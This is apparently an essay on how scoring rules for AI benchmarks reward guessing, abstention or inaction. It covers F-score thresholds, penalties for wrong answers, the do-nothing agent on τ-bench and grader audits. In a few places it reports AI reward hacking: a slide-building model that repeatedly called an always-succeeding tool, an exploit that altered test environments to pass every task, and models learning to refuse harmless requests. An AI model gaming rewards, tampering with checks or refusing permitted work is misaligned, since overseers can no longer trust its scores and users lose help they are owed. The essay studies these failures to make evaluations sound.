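The threshold on the right-hand side is half the F-score that the system gets by abstaining. An F-score cannot exceed 100%, so the threshold cannot exceed 50%, and a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the F-score. Wei and colleagues prove this weaker result. For most systems the threshold is much lower. Careful would raise its F-score with any answer that has more than a 32% chance of being right. Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2% on SimpleQA, would need only more than a 4% chance. If it guessed on every skipped question with the 5% success rate assumed earlier, its F-score would rise to 8.9%, while its share of wrong answers would rise from 20% to 91%.

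Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the equivalent result for classifiers. If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Whether to label an item positive therefore depends on the other items in the test. An item with a 10% chance of being positive should be labelled positive if it is the most likely in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 67%, so the threshold is about 33% and the same item should be labelled negative. Neither decision depends on how harmful a false positive would be.

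Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, maximises its expected F1 by labelling every item positive. In their case study, a classifier could assign any of 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles. If it lacks the information to recognise a rare label, maximising macro-averaged F1 leads it to assign that label frequently.

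The same happens in question answering. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being right on every question. If it answers k of the N questions, its F-score is about 2k × 0.02/(N + k), which rises with k. Its F-score is highest, at about 2%, when it answers all 1,000 questions and gets about 980 wrong. Near-silent made no errors and has about the same F-score.

### A penalty for wrong answers

As an alternative without this loophole, Wei and colleagues describe a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer, averaged over all questions. An answer with a chance q of being right has an expected value of q − p(1 − q), which is positive if

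q > p/(1 + p).

The threshold is 50% for p = 1, 75% for p = 3 and 90% for p = 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses p = 100 in some test prompts, which raises the threshold to 99%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of 1/3 gives a blind guess an average score of zero. Unlike the F-score's threshold, these thresholds do not depend on how the system does on other questions.

The ranking depends on p. Careful scores higher than Full when p is above the ratio of right answers lost to errors avoided, which is 90/310, or about 0.29. Near-silent scores higher than Careful when p is above the same ratio for that pair, 500/90, or about 5.6. Careful scores highest at p = 1, the value in Artificial Analysis's net score, and Near-silent scores highest at p = 9.

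Near-silent should win if one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good, as might be true of drug doses. Careful's 90 errors would then outweigh its 510 right answers, so its users would be better off without it. Near-silent's score of 0.01 also shows that it is barely better than a system that never answers, which can't be seen from its 100% accuracy on answered questions.

But Careful's −0.30 is a poor guide to what the model could do at that penalty. Suppose that 400 of its 600 answers each had a 95% chance of being right and the other 200 each had a 65% chance, for an expected total of 380 + 130 = 510 right answers. If it had given only the 400, it would have scored (380 − 9 × 20)/1,000 = 0.20, far ahead of Near-silent. Careful answers too readily for p = 9, and its developer could fix this with a stricter cutoff if the model's confidence scores are good enough. A ranking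 at p = 9 is therefore unfair to a developer who tuned the system for p = 1.

Near-silent's lead over Silent may also be luck. One error among its ten answers would have reduced its score to zero, and two would have made it negative.

None of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 got 90% of its attempted questions right, so at p = 9 a system that answered nothing would have outscored them all. An evaluator who uses a high penalty should therefore show the zero line in the results. Otherwise, readers may think the top-ranked system is useful even when it scores below a system that answers nothing.

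### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model can adjust to a penalty only if it knows about it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it, and that new hallucination tests won't help while the dominant benchmarks keep their scoring. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, developed the proposal further and examined ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

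They propose "open rubrics", which tell the model in the prompt how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. The prompt can state a penalty p for each wrong answer, or it can give 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, where t = p/(1 + p). Both versions rank systems in the same order, and in both, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above t. With p = 3, Silent scores 0, but with the equivalent t = 0.75, it scores 0.75, Near-silent 0.7525 and Careful 0.81. A reader who doesn't know that a system can score 0.75 without answering anything might think all three are good.

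An open rubric can also remove differences in how willing models are to guess. On SimpleQA without a stated scoring rule, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the prompt told both models that they would lose nothing by guessing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Epoch AI's guessing prompt for SimpleQA Verified likewise sets no penalty for wrong answers.

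Kalai and colleagues then tested whether penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. Each cell below gives the SimpleQA score without and with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
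| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. A penalty of 1 gives developers a reason to adopt the check, because the check then raises every model's score, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Even without the check, all four models scored higher when the prompt stated the penalty.

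Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the prompt stated a penalty of zero. But in that condition they replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, so a system that answered nothing would have scored higher.

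Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, although evaluators would then have to put numbers on different harms. They also acknowledge that sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained leaves out useful hedges such as "I would guess".

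### Do models follow the stated rule?

A model may also abstain more because of a prompt's wording rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds, and some added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

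| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention. An evaluator who saw only the 92% figure might conclude that the models were careful because the stakes were high.

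A model that constantly abstains may still be following the rule, since it should abstain at all three thresholds if it gives itself less than a 50% chance on nearly every question. But without the extra line, some models also made inconsistent choices, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the model. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their own answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it, but the threshold still had almost no effect on their decisions.

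These results come from small models. Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did respond to the threshold, but larger models do not always respond well. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, told to abstain when its chance of being right was below 10%, declined 47% of the questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores fell well below zero on the harder benchmarks. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help.

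Prompt wording can affect how often a model abstains, even at an extreme confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to ask for help if their confidence was below a given level. The researchers tried 20 prompts on one model. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should almost always ask for help, only 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%.

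Training might teach models to follow the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model that can follow any confidence target the user states. For a target a, the training reward sets the penalty to a/(1 − a), so a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. The paper describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training but failed to produce a consistent strategy. Other researchers had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty well.

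Moon's own attempt shows how fragile such training can be. He trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised that rate to more than 93%, although the scoring rule had not changed. A later version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence still made it stop abstaining.

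An evaluator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, which guarantees that coverage won't rise as the penalty does. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. Coverage fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, this method clearly scored higher than asking the models to choose between answering and "I abstain". But when Moon applied a correction based on one set of questions to another set about more obscure facts, the system answered too many questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than if it had answered none.

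### c@1 and generalised risk

In 2011, Anselmo Peñas and Alvaro Rodrigo proposed c@1, which needs no penalty because each unanswered question earns credit equal to the system's own overall accuracy. Careful gets 51% of all questions right, so its 400 unanswered questions earn 0.51 points each, or 204 in total, and its score is (510 + 204)/1,000 = 71.4%. Silent has an overall accuracy of zero, so its unanswered questions earn nothing.

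The credit is a poor estimate of what a system would have achieved by answering. If Careful is the same model as Full, it would have got only 90 of the 400 questions right, so the other 114 points in effect reward it for not answering.

c@1 also has a threshold above which guessing pays. If n now includes the question under consideration, answering it pays if

q > c/(N + n − 1).

For Careful, this threshold is 510/1,399, or 36%. For Near-silent it is about 0.5%, so almost any guess would raise its expected score. A strong system with 900 right answers, no wrong ones and 100 abstentions should answer another question only if it has more than an 82% chance of being right. Under c@1, a strong system therefore needs much more confidence than a weak one to justify answering, although a wrong answer does a user the same harm whichever system gives it.

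Traub and colleagues replace the error rate on answered items with generalised risk, which a model cannot lower by guessing, because an extra answer either raises it or leaves it unchanged. A model that answers nothing therefore scores a perfect 0%, so generalised risk needs to be reported with a second number, such as coverage or overall accuracy. Averaging generalised risk over every level of coverage, as Traub and colleagues do, also removes the reward for not answering, because the average includes 100% coverage.

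Overall accuracy and generalised risk together contain everything needed for a penalty score:

penalty score = overall accuracy − p × generalised risk.

If an evaluator publishes both the share of items answered correctly and the share answered wrongly, readers can choose their own penalty p. For example, Careful got 51% right and 9% wrong, so a reader who thinks an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good would set p = 3 and calculate a score of 0.51 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.24.

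### Filling in missing answers

Forecasting contests have a similar problem, because a forecaster could answer only the easy questions. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To keep every question in each forecaster's average, an organiser can fill in any missing forecasts.

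ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark launched in 2024, has replaced missing forecasts with 50% for questions generated from datasets and with the crowd's forecast for questions taken from prediction markets.

If a skipped question is scored as a 50% forecast, it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of x expects a score of x(1 − x), which is never above 0.25, so skipping cannot improve the expected score. Only a badly calibrated forecaster gains by skipping. For example, someone who says 95% for events that happen 60% of the time averages 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for skipping.

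The crowd's forecast is a much more generous replacement. Suppose the crowd has a Brier score of 0.10 on 500 market questions, and a system scores 0.14 on these and 0.18 on 500 dataset questions, for an average of 0.16. If the system skips all the market questions, the organiser fills in the crowd's forecasts and the system's average improves to 0.14. Because skipping questions can improve a score this way, the organiser has to report the share of filled-in forecasts next to it.

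The peer score on Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. A forecaster who skips a question gets zero for it, the same as for an average performance. Forecasters who expect to do worse than average on a question can therefore raise their expected total by skipping it. Someone who makes no forecasts ranks above everyone whose total is negative, but getting a high total still requires making forecasts that beat the average.

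For multiple-choice questions with four options, the natural replacement for an unanswered item is a random guess, which is worth 25% on average. This credit produces the fixed-credit row in the opening table and ranks systems the same way as a penalty of 1/3 per wrong answer. Silent scores 25%, so readers can interpret the score only if the evaluator states that baseline. A replacement that performs better than random guessing would let weak systems raise their scores by answering nothing.

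### Multiplying a total by an accuracy factor

In some tasks nobody knows how many items there are to find, so there is no fixed denominator. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software. The final in 2025 awarded points for successful work and multiplied them by a factor based on r, the share of a team's submissions that were accurate:

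factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

BLEU's brevity penalty is also a factor that multiplies a score, but it corrects a precision score for missing output. Here the factor multiplies a total, so a team with one perfect submission earns only the points for that submission. If a team submits nothing, r is undefined, but the team's score is zero whatever value the factor takes.

The factor is 0.94 if half of a team's submissions are accurate, 0.68 if a quarter are, and 0.34 if a tenth are. If each right answer earns one point, the factor takes only about 15 points from Full's 600, despite its 400 errors, so Full easily beats Careful. Careful would gain from one more submission, even one with only a 2% chance of being right. The rule therefore deters teams from flooding the contest with bad submissions, but it does little to discourage a moderate number of guesses.

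That may suit a contest where software can check submissions easily and a missed security flaw does serious harm. It would suit a software project less well if its maintainers had to read every report. At half an hour per false report, Full's 400 errors would take them 200 hours.

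## Writing denominator rules into an evaluation

Suppose a manager tells a developer to "build a bug detector with at least 95% precision". On the test of 1,000 software changes, System A fails because only 84 of its 120 flags (70%) are correct. System B passes because it raises only one flag, which is correct. System C flags nothing, so its precision is 0/0, and whether it passes depends on how the acceptance check handles that case.

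| How the check works | System C |
|---|---|
| Records 0/0 as zero | Fails |
| Records 0/0 as one | Passes |
| Leaves 0/0 undefined and accepts if precision is at least 95% | Fails |
| Leaves 0/0 undefined and rejects if precision is below 95% | Passes |
| Avoids dividing and accepts if correct flags ≥ 0.95 × all flags | Passes |

Software often stores an undefined value as "not a number", and checking whether that value is larger or smaller than another always returns false. C's precision is therefore neither "at least 95%" nor "below 95%", so the outcome depends on which of the two the programmer tested. Rewriting the test to avoid division doesn't help, because 0 ≥ 0.95 × 0 is true and C would pass.

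### A fuller specification

The manager could write this instead:

1. The test has 4,000 software changes, 400 of them faulty. A team independent of the developer chooses and labels them, and the developer does not see them before the test.
2. The detector runs once on each change and returns "faulty", "clean" or "not assessed". A warning of any strength counts as "faulty". It is correct if it names the actual fault, and otherwise it is a false alarm.
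3. A crash, a refusal, an unreadable answer or a run of more than ten minutes counts as "not assessed". If the change was faulty, the detector has missed a fault. If the test machine fails, the team repeats the run.
4. Only the independent team may exclude a change. It must decide before it sees any verdicts, and the exclusion applies to every detector.
5. If the detector flags nothing, the team reports its precision as undefined and the detector fails.
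6. The detector must return "faulty" or "clean" for at least 3,600 changes and find at least 200 faults. Its results must also show, with 95% confidence, that its precision is at least 95%.
7. The team publishes the numbers of correct flags, false alarms, missed faults, unassessed changes (by cause) and excluded changes, along with the verdict on each change and the version of the test.

Clause 1 stops the developer from choosing easy changes. It takes a lot of work, because people have to label 4,000 changes, and they will overlook some faults. If a detector flags a real fault that the labellers missed, the flag counts as a false alarm. The team can re-examine disputed flags, along with a sample of the flags it accepted, so that it doesn't correct errors in only one direction.

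Clause 2 prevents a detector from getting its wrong flags ignored by attaching a disclaimer to every doubtful one. But it also gives developers no credit for separating mild warnings from serious ones, a distinction engineers might find useful.

Under clause 3, a detector can't improve its score by crashing on difficult changes, but a tight time limit can make a capable detector fail. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that timeouts caused more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench, and about 68% with some harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Two harnesses running GPT-5.4 differed by 20 percentage points under the standard limit, and a longer limit closed the gap. When the maintainers repaired tasks with tight limits, they made sure the reference solution and the grading code had at least 1.5 times the resources they needed. A bug-detection test has no reference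 solution, so the team would first have to time an existing tool on the largest changes.

Clause 4 prevents anyone from removing a detector's failures after seeing them. But a broken item found late stays in the score until the next version of the test. A leaderboard can limit the damage by publishing both versions. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of that benchmark's 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, and directs readers to a separate version that omits those tasks.

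Clause 5 catches System C. It is fair here because the test has faults to find.

System B fails clause 6 because it finds one fault instead of 200. The minimum coverage alone would not rule it out, because B could call the other 3,999 changes "clean". The required confidence is also why the test grew from 1,000 changes to 4,000. By the exact binomial method, a detector needs 59 flags to show 95% precision if all are correct, 93 if one is a false alarm, and 124 if two are. The original test had only 100 faults, so a detector with two false alarms could not have made the 122 correct flags required.

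On the larger test, a detector that finds exactly 200 faults can have up to four false alarms. Detectors that are only slightly better than the target will therefore usually fail the clause. If a detector raises about 204 flags and its true precision is 96%, the chance that it has four or fewer false alarms is less than one in ten. At 99%, the chance is more than nine in ten. A manager who wants a 96% detector to pass reliably needs a much larger test or a lower target.

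Clause 7 lets readers calculate other scores from the same results. Keeping the records takes work, and a developer who learns the contents of the test could train on them. To reduce that risk, the team can publish verdicts under code numbers and keep the changes private.

### Scoring simple strategies first

An evaluator can find many of these problems before testing any real system by calculating what a few simple strategies would score. Here are the scores for four such strategies on the original 1,000 changes, with System A's for comparison.

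| Strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 84% | 76% | 94.8% |
| Flag nothing (System C) | undefined | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Make one safe flag (System B) | 100% | 1% | 2% | 90.1% |
| Flag everything | 10% | 100% | 18% | 10.0% |
| System A with its 52 errors dropped | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that raises one safe flag has higher precision than System A, and one that flags everything has higher recall, so an evaluator should not rank systems by either metric alone. System A beats the first three strategies on F1 and accuracy, but only narrowly on accuracy. If it had 85 false alarms instead of 36, its accuracy would be 89.9%, lower than that of a system that flags nothing.

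Dropping the errors gives the best score on all four metrics. Only a rule about exclusions, such as clause 4, can prevent this. Changing the formula would not help, because the errors are gone before anyone applies it.

All of these strategies fail the fuller specification, but so does System A, whose precision is 70%. The manager may want that result, or the target may be too strict, since A found 84 of the 100 faults and raised 36 false alarms. A specification that no system could meet would also rule out the simple strategies, so the evaluator should also test a system that ought to pass.

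*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the grading programs of agent benchmarks. For each Terminal-Bench task, it grades the results of the reference solution, of the reference solution cut short, and of a run that does nothing. It also grades copies of the correct result with one output file corrupted. Among its other checks, it deletes a single test from the grading program to see whether any of its sample attempts reveals the gap.

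The same deletion test works on a specification. Without the requirement to find 200 faults, the four simple strategies would still fail, because one flag is too few to show 95% precision. But a detector that correctly flagged the 59 most obvious faults and called everything else clean would pass, despite missing 341 of the 400 faults. When a specification sets a minimum count, the evaluator should therefore test the smallest output that meets it, as well as a single safe prediction.

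### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, shows what can happen if nobody publishes the score of a silent system. An agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and can change its database. It passes a task if the database ends up in the expected state and, for some tasks, if its replies contain certain text.

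In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses. The database should not change, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes. An agent that replied with all the data it could find passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

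Zhu and colleagues report that the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which they list at 35%. The result depends on the version of the GPT-4o agent. Sierra's *tau-bench* lists GPT-4o at 42.0% with the model's built-in tool calling, and at 36.5% and 32.5% with two methods in which the model writes its actions as text. The do-nothing agent therefore beats both text-based versions and trails the built-in version by the equivalent of two tasks out of 50. The slides for Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* attribute a score of 35% to a different model, o3-mini-high.

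Later models also had trouble beating the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 language models on 50 of the airline tasks with the same agent software. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of these tasks (38%). Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. GPT-5 was not necessarily a worse representative than an agent that never answers, because it may have passed many of the tasks that require a change, all of which the do-nothing agent fails. Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, so at least eight of them must have required some action, but GPT-5's 15 passes could all have been on tasks that required none. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would have shown how many of each kind GPT-5 passed.

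τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task on every one of several attempts, as a measure of consistency. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 60.4% on one attempt to 38.3% on four. The do-nothing agent's scores don't fall at all, because it does the same thing every time.

An agent that takes no action scores 19/50, even though the denominator includes all 50 tasks. The fault is in the numerator, because the checks for those 19 tasks only detect whether something went wrong, and nothing goes wrong if the agent does nothing. A fixed denominator therefore protects a score from gaming only if each success requires evidence that the system did something right.

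Zhu and colleagues turned this and other failures into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Three of them apply directly here:

- Item O.b.3 requires expected answers that are too complex to guess.
- Item O.g.3 requires an expected final state that trivial changes cannot produce.
- Item R.13 asks benchmark developers to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

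τ-bench failed all three. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA met R.13, and it did so by reporting the results of a search engine, which is not a do-nothing agent. The checklist itself leaves room for interpretation. The paper treats the do-nothing result as a failure of "task validity", meaning that only an agent with the right skills should be able to complete a task. Yet the project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and takes the points off elsewhere.

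The project's code repository reportedly has a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from getting its 38%. Sierra has also added many fixes from outside audits to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The successor, τ²-bench, still seems to have the weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that 24 of its airline tasks require no change to the database, and that doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of them. If these come from the usual set of 50, a do-nothing agent would score 46%, more than on the original.

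According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench still grades airline tasks by the database and required text. For 112 retail tasks, it adds a check in which a language model evaluates a list of statements about the conversation. Only 40 of those tasks have any statements. The list is empty for the other 72, so no agent can fail the new check on them.

A stricter grader could require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the refusal. The do-nothing agent would then fail, but an agent that looked up every ticket and refused every request would still pass. To catch that agent, the evaluator could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. This roughly doubles the number of conversations to write and run.

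### Trained systems that produce little

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a trained model or research agent met an explicit ratio target by producing almost nothing. Researchers used the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as a deliberate test. The factuality experiments are closer examples, but Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek model had a pass-or-fail reward rather than a ratio target, and nobody had set a precision target for the terse FAITH model.

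*Learning to Present* (2026) gives a clearer example of inaction. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to build slide decks by calling tools. One tool reviewed the deck and always reported success, whether or not the deck had changed. At one checkpoint, the model called this tool on all 35 of its turns. It made no slides and scored zero for quality, but still received a total reward of 0.35, or about 0.01 per turn. At an earlier checkpoint, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool on the other 33 turns.

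That reward was a sum, but if the developers had tracked the share of tool calls that succeeded, the model would presumably have scored 35/35. The paper recommends that such tools either carry a penalty for each use or earn less reward each time. The equivalent for a ratio would be to divide the number of finished slides by a total fixed in advance.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related pattern, called "decision hacking", in models that process images and text. If the reward penalizes one kind of mistake more than another, a model can learn to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests. However, these experiments did not use accuracy on answered questions as the reward.

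The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Developers can easily see that a model has stopped producing output, and they may fix the reward without publishing anything. A convincing report would need to include the exact target the system was given, how much output it produced before and after training, and some evidence that it could have met the target while doing more.

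### When the specification misses a loophole

One objection is that even a longer specification can't foresee every loophole, and the history of Terminal-Bench supports this. Version 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and attempts to exploit its tasks before release. Within months, it had more than 50 open defect reports, and a later audit found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Extra rules can also create errors. In more than half of those 28 tasks, the instructions and the grading code disagreed. For example, one task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this requirement.

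The usual reply is to publish the raw counts, as clause 7 requires, so that others who find a loophole can calculate a better score without running the system again. The evaluator doesn't have to anticipate which score a reader will want.

Publishing the counts exposes loopholes in the formula, but not errors in the counts themselves. A table showing that the do-nothing agent passed 19 of 50 airline tasks does not show that it took no action in any of them, but a log of each run would. Zhang and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which an exploit solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could alter, and the grader accepted their output without checking it. The denominator included every task, and the published counts would have shown every task as passed.

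Records of individual tasks and runs allow a deeper check, but reviewers may disagree about what they find. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four reviews of τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged the first task as faulty, but a manual review and an audit by Amazon did not. In another task, three of the four reviews flagged a programming error that marked correct actions as wrong.

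Publishing the records helps only if someone can act on them in time. Readers of a leaderboard can recalculate a score months later and change their minds. But reinforcement learning uses the score to update the model after every batch of attempts, so a loophole may have shaped the model's behaviour long before anyone looks at the counts. A developer who uses a ratio as a reward should run the simple strategies before training starts, and monitor both the score and the amount of output during training.
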